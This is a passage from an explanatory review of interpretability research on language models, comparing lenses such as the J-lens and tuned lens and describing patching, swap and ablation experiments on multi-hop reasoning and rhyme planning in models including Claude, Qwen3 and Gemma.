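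The same thing happened on other prompts. When the model read a protein sequence, the J-lens showed a coherent series of intermediate concepts, while the tuned lens showed the next letter of the sequence. On a poem and on a face drawn in text characters, the tuned lens showed blank space because that came next.

### Six sets of prompts

For a larger comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, which they call multihop, association, multilingual, order of operations, poetry and typo. Each prompt requires the model to compute a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word of the output. The researchers applied each lens at one position per prompt and counted a concept as recovered if it was among the lens's top *k* words at any layer:

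pass@*k* = concepts recovered in the top *k* ÷ all concepts

They calculated this for a range of values of *k*, plotted the results against the logarithm of *k*, and measured the area under the curve. A lens that always ranked the right concept first would score 1. Because of the logarithm, moving a concept from 10th place to 1st raises the score by as much as moving it from 100th to 10th.

The J-lens came first on all six sets, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and much larger on the other four. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. It is trained to predict the next token, which in those two sets was a full stop or a line break, so its training did little to make it show anything else.

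The ranking reversed when the researchers measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network. A lens's success at predicting the output is therefore poor evidence that it shows the model's intermediate steps.

*J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner's test, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next few tokens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. The test did not check whether either lens recovered intermediate concepts. The result is still a reason for some caution about using the J-lens on very small models, since it also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, where one might expect averaging over future positions to help.

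Pass@*k* counts a concept as recovered if it appears at any layer, so a lens could score well even if it showed "Mars" after "red". Claims about the order of the model's steps therefore need separate evidence.

### Three steps in one forward pass

Arithmetic provides that evidence, because each result depends on the one before. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly. The calculation has three dependent steps:

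1. 4 + 17 = 21
2. 21 × 2 = 42
3. 42 + 7 = 49

At the last token of the prompt, the J-lens showed none of these numbers in the first third of the network. All three then rose in the rankings together until around layer 71, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. Swapping in different values changed the answer at the same depths, which suggests that the order comes from the computation and not from the lens.

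The timing is fairly coarse because the researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so a gap of eight on their scale is only two samples. The early climb also means that a number's first appearance in the rankings doesn't reliably show that the model has finished computing it.

The J-lens can also show steps unrelated to the text the model is writing. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

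These lists show the result of each step but little about how the model computed it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* makes this point by distinguishing tools that find a model's variables from tools that find its algorithms, and it puts the J-lens firmly in the first group. When Gurnee and colleagues used J-lens directions to map the same sum in Sonnet 4.5, the number 21 appeared in the map with no visible input from the 4. The multiplication was easier to follow because the map included the word "doubled".

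### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can identify only concepts whose names fit in a single token. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. On 126 multi-hop prompts whose bridge entities were one to four tokens long, Gurnee and colleagues found that recovery fell sharply as the names got longer. Many people and places in ordinary multi-hop questions have names several tokens long.

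They tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, then averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. The template lens worked about equally well for long and short names, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer in early layers without the intermediate steps. This is probably because both lenses learn which activations come before a word rather than measuring what an activation causes.

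A ranked list also doesn't show how the concepts are related. If a list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can guess the connection. But if a prompt describes two people and two birthplaces, a list of all four names wouldn't show which person the model matched with which place.

In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed any concepts it could put into words, or the J-lens may be failing to read them. One experiment suggests that the model's own processing does change at about that depth. Gurnee and colleagues fed it an artificial blend of two country names and tracked the activations without using the J-lens. In early layers the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 they settled on one country or the other. This doesn't show that the early layers contain nothing readable,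 so the J-lens could still miss a lookup there.

A model can use information that does not appear in the J-lens lists. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. The researchers suggest that routine processing can bypass the J-space. If so, a well-practised chain of reasoning might bypass it too.

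### A short horizon and a proposed correction

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical account of what the J-lens measures. They show that if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the model's present and future final vectors:

*J* = Cov(final vectors, *h*) · Cov(*h*)⁻¹

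Here Cov stands for covariance, which measures how quantities vary together. The result implies that if activations were Gaussian, the J-lens would be a fitted predictor like the tuned lens, though of a different target. This makes the contrast between them less sharp than it first appears. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the two lenses clearly behave differently in practice, but how much they differ may depend on the model.

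The J-lens differs from an ideal readout because the later layers are not linear and the activations are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from both sources shrink as the lens is applied closer to the output. This could explain why the lens fails in early layers, but those layers may also contain less for it to read.

Yan and colleagues also measured how strongly each position affects each later one, using the squared size of the Jacobian between them. A small share of the position pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or to its near neighbours, which they call the short horizon. Others involved a few positions that affect many later ones or receive information from many earlier ones. So although the J-lens formally averages over everything the model might output later, much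 of the average comes from the next few tokens and a small number of influential positions.

Their proposed correction is to build the lens from only the strongest pairs. To test it, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept appeared in the top ten:

| Position pairs used | Multihop | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.58 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 16.35 | 22.14 |
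| Strongest 10% | 15.78 | 22.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 13.26 | 16.45 |
| Only a position's effect on itself | 13.28 | 17.07 |
| Only effects on later positions | 16.75 | 15.02 |

Using the strongest 20% raised the average by about 18%, but didn't improve the result for multi-hop questions, the closest match to the Dallas example. The count also rises when the same concept shows up in more places, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the lens found concepts it had missed. Yan and colleagues had hoped to separate the short-horizon predictions from the intermediate concepts by including or excluding each position's effect on itself, but this didn't work because the two tended to rise and fall together. They describe the research as still in progress.

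### Finding a step the model did not use

A probe can also make the opposite error, by finding Texas when the model used the shortcut to answer the Dallas question. The probe may have learned the first hop itself. If every training prompt that mentions Dallas is labeled "Texas", the probe can get the label right by detecting Dallas. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on Texan cities left out of its training.

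The problem is harder when the model does represent Texas, perhaps as part of what it knows about Dallas, but produces "Austin" without using that information. The probe correctly detects Texas, so training it better won't help. The mistake is to conclude that Texas was a step in the computation because the model represents it.

The J-lens should be less prone to this error because its directions come from effects on the model's output. But these effects are averaged over other texts, so a direction that usually affects the output may have no effect on a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and found "Spanish" in the J-lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, but when it had to continue the text, it still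 wrote in Spanish.

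## Testing whether the model uses the intermediate step

As the Spanish example shows, a model can represent a concept without using it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how this can happen in the same set of commentaries as Dehaene and colleagues. A model reads the name "Michael Jordan" before it reads the text that follows, so it retrieves many facts about him at once, such as "basketball" and "Chicago", and later layers pick out whichever fact is relevant. A lens could therefore show "Chicago" in a sentence that is only about sport. Similarly, a model that reads "Dallas" may retrieve Texas whatever the question is.

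To find out whether the answer depends on Texas, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Swapping replaces one concept with another within an activation, and ablation removes a concept.

Patching usually relies on a pair of matched prompts. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), researchers built each pair by keeping the wording and changing only the subject, which also changes the bridge entity and the answer. A partner for the Dallas prompt could ask about Oakland, which makes the bridge entity California and the answer Sacramento. The researchers would run the model on the Oakland prompt, copy in one component's activation from the Dallas run, and calculate:

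effect = (*m* after patching − *m* for Oakland) ÷ (*m* for Dallas − *m* for Oakland)

Here *m* measures how strongly the model favours "Austin" over "Sacramento". An effect of 0 means the component made no difference, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the Dallas result.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that when a patch restores the right answer, this is evidence that the activation carries information the model needs. That information may not be the bridge entity, because an activation from the Dallas run could contain the city, the state and even the answer, and a patch copies all of them. A swap can test more specifically whether the model uses the bridge entity.

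### From spider to ant

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the J-lens showed "spider" at the middle layers. The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant" as follows:

1. They took the J-lens directions for the two words at a given layer, written *p* for "spider" and *q* for "ant" below.
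2. They worked out how much of each direction the activation *h* contained. Because the directions can overlap, they measured both together, by finding the amounts *s* and *a* for which *s* *p* + *a* *q* came closest to *h*.
3. They exchanged the two amounts: new *h* = *h* + (*a* − *s*) *p* + (*s* − *a*) *q*.
4. They did this at every token position and let the model finish its forward pass.

For example, if *h* contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", the new activation would contain 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The rest of the activation stays the same, including whatever represents that the question is about legs.

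After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. The prompt contained neither "ant" nor "6", and the researchers inserted only the "ant" direction, so the model apparently retrieved the number of legs on an ant itself. The main alternative explanation is that the "ant" direction already contained some of the direction for "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this separately on a larger set of prompts.

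### Earlier tests on open-weight models

Two studies from 2024 had already looked for this kind of dependence. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, built a dataset called TwoHopFact, with 45,595 prompts covering 52 types of fact. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for which the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is his mother, Lula. They tested each hop separately in three Llama 2 models:

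- For the first hop, they compared this prompt with a similar one about another song, such as "Thriller". Using the logit lens, they checked whether "Superstition" raised the score for Stevie Wonder. It did so about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.
- For the second hop, they nudged the activation in the direction that raised the Stevie Wonder score fastest. They then checked whether the output moved towards what the model gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so about 60% of the time, again compared with 50% by chance.

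About 40% of prompts passed both tests, compared with 25% expected by chance. Results varied widely between types of fact. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) had a pass rate above 64%, the researchers' threshold for strong evidence. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

The nudge in the second test is tiny, and the researchers recorded only whether its effect was positive or negative, so a weak influence counts as much as a decisive one. The test can show that a route from Stevie Wonder to Lula exists, but not that it determined the answer.

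In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked why models fail on two-hop questions when they know both facts. They studied six Llama and Pythia models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To read an activation, they inserted it into a second prompt that led the model to describe it in words. When the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the entity linking the two facts (John Lennon in this example) first became readable at about layer 8, at the end of the phrase describing it. The answer first became readable at about layer 17, at the end of the prompt.

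This fits a two-step route, but at the final position in three of the six models, the bridge entity first became readable slightly later, on average, than the answer did. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't show that a model found the answer to any particular question before the bridge entity.

Biran and colleagues suspected that the second hop sometimes starts too late, after the layers that store the fact it needs. To test this, they took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the model from there. This method, called back-patching, runs the later activation through the earlier layers. It corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

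That range is generous, because Biran and colleagues counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some could work by luck. Still, the results suggest that many failures come from where the model stores its facts rather than from missing knowledge.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

In a 2025 Anthropic study, Lindsey and colleagues examined a similar question in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their attribution graph for the Dallas prompt had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin.

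Because the graph comes from a replacement model, the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activity. Haiku named other state capitals when they suppressed the "Dallas" features, and gave words that weren't capitals when they suppressed the "say a capital" features. They took the California features for the swap that produced "Sacramento" from a matching prompt about Oakland.

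The procedure guaranteed some of the agreement between graph and model. It held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so features below that layer had to respond as the graph predicted. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output, such as the change to "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

The direct path makes this result harder to interpret. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) models such cases as a mixture of two routes. For the Dallas question, its formula becomes:

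P(Austin) ≈ P(two-step route) × P(Texas given Dallas) × P(Austin given Texas) + P(direct route) × P(Austin given direct route)

Suppose the two-step route has a weight of 0.7 and each of its hops succeeds 90% of the time, while the direct route has a weight of 0.3 and succeeds 80% of the time. The probability of Austin is then 0.57 + 0.24 = 0.81. Removing Texas perfectly would eliminate the first term but leave Austin with a probability of 0.24. The formula is only a rough guide, because a real network adds the contributions of both routes in the same forward pass rather than choosing between them.

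Changing "Dallas" in the prompt would disrupt both routes, so it can't separate them. *Layer-Order Inversion* therefore left the prompt intact and inserted altered activations partway through the run. The swap to "Sacramento", also made partway through, shows that the two-step route can override the direct one, but not how much each contributed to the original answer.

### Swaps on many prompts

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the spider experiment on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge entity. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer matching the replacement became the model's top answer. This happened on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are strong results because a swap would rarely produce that particular answer by chance. But with only 50 prompts, the gap between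 Haiku and the larger models could be partly luck.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether swapping "spider" for "ant" worked only because the "ant" direction contained some of "6". If so, the swap should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6" directly. They applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. In the successful trials, swapping the bridge entity (here, the animal) took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. The model therefore seems to use the bridge entity before it has computed the answer.

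This control also helps test an alternative explanation that Nanda considered. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might represent "French" and "capital city" in parallel, then add the two directions to get "Paris", instead of first identifying France and then finding its capital. Swapping France for China would still change the answer to "Beijing", but the computation would have one step fewer than it appeared to have. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well at the same layers. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the capital, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude.

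Nanda and two collaborators tried to replicate the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, but got a different result. Swapping the bridge entity had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The arithmetic experiment also failed to replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. A successful swap in one model is therefore limited evidence that another model takes the same steps. Without the timing control, a successful swap could also make a computation seem to involve more sequential steps than it does.

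### Which part of the representation matters

The J-lens could miss other representations of the bridge entity that affect the answer. To check, Gurnee and colleagues used their bridge-entity probes, which they had built without the J-lens. They split each probe's direction into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

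They repeated the swap on 90 prompts, using one component at a time:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remaining component | 28% |
| Remaining component, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remaining component acts through the J-space. Later layers could read the inserted concept from that component and write it back into the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues prevented this by fixing the relevant J-space values at their levels in the unaltered run, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

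Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little effect on the answer, although the drop to 6% probably exaggerates this somewhat. Holding the J-space fixed prevents the swap from acting through it, but also keeps the original bridge entity there. If the original is China and the replacement is France, the later layers still receive a clear signal for China, which competes with the swap.

### Removing the strongest concepts

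Swaps require researchers to know the bridge entity in advance, but an ablation can test how much a task depends on the J-space as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions from the activation at each token position, across a range of layers. They kept any direction whose word was among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the ablation would not just stop the model from saying its answer.

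They applied this to Sonnet 4.5 at three strengths, which differed in the range of layers affected, and measured performance on 14 tasks. Accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from near perfect to near zero under the heaviest ablation. Several other tasks were almost unaffected even then:

- classifying the sentiment of a text
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical
- picking the odd one out
- answering multiple-choice knowledge questions
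- finding an answer within a given passage

Under ablation, the model could still choose a fact from a list, but it did much worse on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the fact itself. Its translation, summarisation and sonnet writing also fell below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. A large drop under ablation is therefore not specific to multi-step reasoning. Some trivia questions may require an unstated intermediate step, since they often describe a person or place without naming it, but that seems unlikely to explain the drop in translation.

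Comparing written with unwritten reasoning is more informative because the problems are the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't have to hold intermediate results in the J-space when it can write them down.

### A character count outside the J-space

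Sonnet 4.5 could break lines at a fixed width without any numbers appearing in the J-lens. But absence from the lens doesn't rule out a weak signal, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened. They replaced any J-lens direction for a number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties, and tried this in three tasks that depend on the same count:

| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
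| Continue the passage | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
| State the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | F | S |

The last task takes two steps, from the line to "forty-six" and from "forty-six" to F. Although the model never output a number in this task, numbers appeared in the J-lens at more positions than when the model stated the length. The results were similar across 11 passages.

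The count the model uses to place line breaks therefore lies outside the J-space, or at least outside the directions for number words. Line-wrapping also involves more than one operation, because the model has to track the length of a line and compare it with the usual width. So a J-space swap with no effect is poor evidence that the model skipped a step, particularly in a task it has practised often.

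Swaps similarly affected some tasks but not others when the passages were in Spanish. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and the pre-euro currency from the peseta to the franc. But after the swap, the model still noticed the change of language when the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks "automatic" if such swaps don't disrupt them, but they cannot predict which tasks those are.

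### What a failed swap means

Sonnet 4.5 did not give the predicted answer on 30% of the two-hop prompts. The model may have used a shortcut on some of them, but a swap can fail for several other reasons.

A swap may fail because it is too weak. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that named a country, month, animal or number and asked for a related fact, such as the capital of France. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. In many of the failures, the predicted answer moved up the ranking without reaching the top, which suggests that the model was using the concept but the swap changed it too little.

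The swap may also use the wrong direction. At normal strength, swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps of numbers never succeeded. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens directions for number words. Swaps succeeded more often when the original concept had been strongly present in the J-lens, but this fits both explanations.

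When a name spans several tokens, it is clearer that a swap can fail because of the tool. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the J-lens directions for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the answer. Swapping directions from the template lens, which represent the whole names, changed it from "Russian" to "German". The model was therefore using the composer's identity, even though the first swap had no effect.

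A model may represent the same entity differently in different contexts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this throughout training by replacing a bridge entity's activation with one for the same entity from a different question. It concluded that models learn to answer new two-hop questions as these representations gradually align. Before they align, replacing the activation for Texas in one question with the one from another might fail, even if the model takes both hops each time.

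Swapping an entity for itself is a useful control. If that swap destroys the right answer, a failed swap between two different entities is weak evidence about whether the model uses the intermediate entity. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports this control for a looped model, which runs the same four layers six times to answer ten-hop questions. Inserting the same entity, reached by a different relation, left the answer unchanged in more than 98% of cases. Inserting a different entity redirected the hops that came soon after it. These results are good evidence that the model uses the identity of the intermediate entity and not other details of how it reached that entity.

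### Whether an intervention can create a step

An intervention can also make a model do something it would not normally do. Back-patching does this deliberately by giving early layers an activation they never receive in an ordinary forward pass. If this corrects the model's answer, it shows what those layers can do with the activation, but not what they did in the original pass.

A swap could mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model answers the Dallas question entirely by the shortcut. It probably still has a mechanism that turns "California" and "capital" into "Sacramento", which it needs to answer direct questions about California's capital. A strong enough California signal might activate that mechanism and override the shortcut. The model would then output "Sacramento" even though its original answer did not depend on Texas.

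This is less of a concern when the swap is no stronger than the original signal. At normal strength, the J-lens swap only exchanges amounts already in the activation. A mechanism that responds to California at that strength would presumably have responded to Texas too, in which case the model was already using Texas. Such swaps also don't automatically have an effect, since the model kept writing in Spanish in the Spanish passages.

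The concern is greater for stronger interventions, including the double-strength swaps, so a swap that needs more force is weaker evidence about the original computation. Nanda points out that J-lens directions contain errors, and that a stronger push amplifies those errors too. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku to below zero, which is outside their normal range. They also found that replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a larger injection to change the answer, and they suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism the model was using.

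## Detecting a word the model has chosen in advance

In a two-hop question, the model uses the bridge entity to produce its next word. A model might also choose a word several words before writing it, and pick the words in between to lead up to it. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the first line constrains how the second line ends but puts few constraints on the words before that ending.

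Suppose the first line ends in "grab it" and the model ends the second line with "rabbit". There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- The model planned the rhyme. It represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and this representation influenced the earlier words of the line as well as the last one.
- The model improvised. It wrote most of the line without having selected an ending, then picked a rhyme when it reached the last word.
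- The model improvised even though its activations already contained information about the rhyme, because it didn't use that information.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to output a particular word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word. They give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so this would be only forward planning.

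### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which traced the two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin", also looked at poems. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token after the first line, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

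When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, as they must if the model plans backward from the rhyme. The graph suggests that the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which raised the score of "like".

To find where the plan was, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word at the newline made Haiku end its line with that word 70% of the time.

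The injections show that Haiku can write towards a word that researchers supply, but not that it normally chooses one itself. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that it does, because Haiku had produced its representation of the word on its own. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may have improvised, or the tool may have had no feature for the planned word.

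### From "fight" to "light"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result from 2026 with a different tool, the J-lens, and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the first line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line.

Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the J-lens direction for "fight" with the one for "light", which changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The model writes "morning" before "light", so the swap affected an earlier word as well as the rhyme.

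This result comes from a single couplet. Because the researchers made the swap at every token position, it also doesn't show where the model stored the plan. The "light" direction might raise the score of "morning" directly, because the two words often occur together. A later word would still be influencing an earlier one, but through a simpler process than composing a line to reach a chosen ending.

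### The same couplet in a smaller model

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have looked for planning in open-weight models. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They count a feature as planning only if it passes two tests:

1. The feature points towards a word that the model writes later. They check this by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction.
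2. Subtracting the feature at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one token between there and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

The first test checks for decodable information and the second for a causal effect. Given the line about the carrot, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so Gemma seems to have improvised the rhyme, whereas Haiku had planned for it.

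The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing the index "1" near the end of the line. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma eight tokens earlier. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and never wrote the "1".

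They ran the procedure on 60 tasks that the model had solved and could classify 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt, or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense. The version of Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one of its failures, it had features for both the right token and a wrong one, and suppressing the feature for the wrong token led it to the correct formula. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model follow the right plan more than it teaches the model to plan.

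### Whether the words before the rhyme change

Two studies from 2026 tested backward planning in couplets more widely, and came to different conclusions.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They didn't train probes or look for features. They changed the rhyme with a steering vector, a direction that they added to the activation at a single token. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, the vector is:

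steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for lines rhyming with "pain" − average activation for lines rhyming with "sick")

Adding this steering vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, usually about as reliably as the model rhymed without steering. By itself, this result is weak evidence of planning. The model has to read that word to know what to rhyme with, so altering the word's activation is a bit like editing the prompt. A model that did not plan its rhymes would respond the same way.

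Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words in between. They took a finished second line, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the blank. If the model had chosen the line's words to lead to a rhyme, it should often fill the blank with a word that has the same rhyme, even without the first line. All 23 models did this more often than chance. Lines written under steering predicted their new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines predicted theirs.

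Shared subject matter could explain some of this. A first line that ends in "night" may well lead to a second line about darkness, in which "light" is a likely last word whether or not the model planned it. The same group's results on question answering are less open to this objection. They intervened at the question mark to steer models towards a different noun, such as "heart" in place of "eye". In all 23 models, this steering also shifted the article before the noun from "an" towards "a".

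Hanna and Ameisen used a similar article test on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle two sometimes wrote "an" correctly, and the 14B model did so in more than 80% of cases.

They used transcoders, which replace parts of a model with more readable features, to find features for the planned noun, such as "accountant". Removing these features made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many of the models' errors. To test whether the "accountant" feature was raising the score of "an" directly, they repeated the experiment while holding all the other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so much of the influence of "accountant" on the article goes through other features,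 such as ones for saying "a" or "an".

A related test shows that a model can work out a later word without planning for it. If there were five dogs and four went away, the sentence should continue "there is 1 dog". Qwen3 models smaller than 14B could often calculate the 1 but wrote "there are 1 dog".

In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning, where the model represents a rhyme in advance, but little backward planning, where that rhyme shapes the words leading up to it. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and amplified those for a new one. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the 14B model. To test whether the rest of the second line had adapted to the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the original and steered versions and had the model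 complete each with the steering still on. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the words in the steered line were no better suited to it.

Their attribution graphs suggest this is because Qwen3 doesn't choose its rhyming word until near the end of the second line. At that point, features that mark the end of a line of poetry direct its attention back to the end of the first line, where it gets the rhyme sound it uses to select the word. This is closer to improvising than to choosing the word in advance, as Haiku did.

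Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The two tests differ in how easily they can detect a weak effect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any tendency towards the right rhyme had to come from the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, which let the model retrieve the new rhyme sound whatever the intermediate words were. If those words adapt only slightly, Maar and colleagues' test could detect the change and Hanna and Ameisen's could miss it. Hanna and Ameisen do report a trend towards such adaptation in the 8B and 14B models. They also found a few features for specific upcoming words that led the model to write whole short phrases, such as "in the night".

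### How a probe can overstate planning

A probe that predicts the rhyme before the model has written the line may not have found a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this using both probes and patching on the same kind of couplet. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activation at the newline, which came about eight tokens before the rhyme on average. In ordinary text, the probes predicted a word that far ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies, but in couplets they did far better. In the largest model of each family, the probes were also clearly more accurate at the newline, where a plan might be, than at the first word of the second line.

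They then replaced the activation at the newline with one from a poem with a different rhyme, and checked whether the model switched to that rhyme. For comparison, they did the same at the last word of the first line. These are the results for some of the models when they patched every layer at once:

| Model | Switched after patching the last word | Switched after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
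| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the newline. The other models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line, although a probe could also read the rhyme at the newline in those models. The exact percentages are uncertain because each model was tested on five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the others is too large to be due to chance.

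Ma and Rui suggest that attention may copy information about the last word to the newline, where no later computation uses it. A probe can learn that lines ending in "fright" are often followed by lines ending in "night". It could then correctly predict "night" from the sound of "fright" alone, even if the model had not yet chosen a word. *Internal Planning in Language Models*, a 2025 study of planning horizons, reports that models keep information about correct continuations that they don't go on to use, so finding a possible future word doesn't show that the model has chosen it.

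The patching result for Gemma 3 27B has a similar limit. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that carry information from the last word to the newline. This information might be only a rhyme sound, whereas Haiku had features for two specific words. Ma and Rui also measured only how the line ended. The evidence about the words in between comes from Maar and colleagues, who found that steering Gemma 3 27B at the newline had effects comparable to steering it at the last word.

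### Looking at the wrong token

A researcher who tests the wrong position can miss a plan. In Haiku, the intervention worked only at the newline. In Gemma 3 27B, the right position depends on the layer. Patching the last word worked in early layers but lost most of its effect at around layer 30, where patching the newline began to work.

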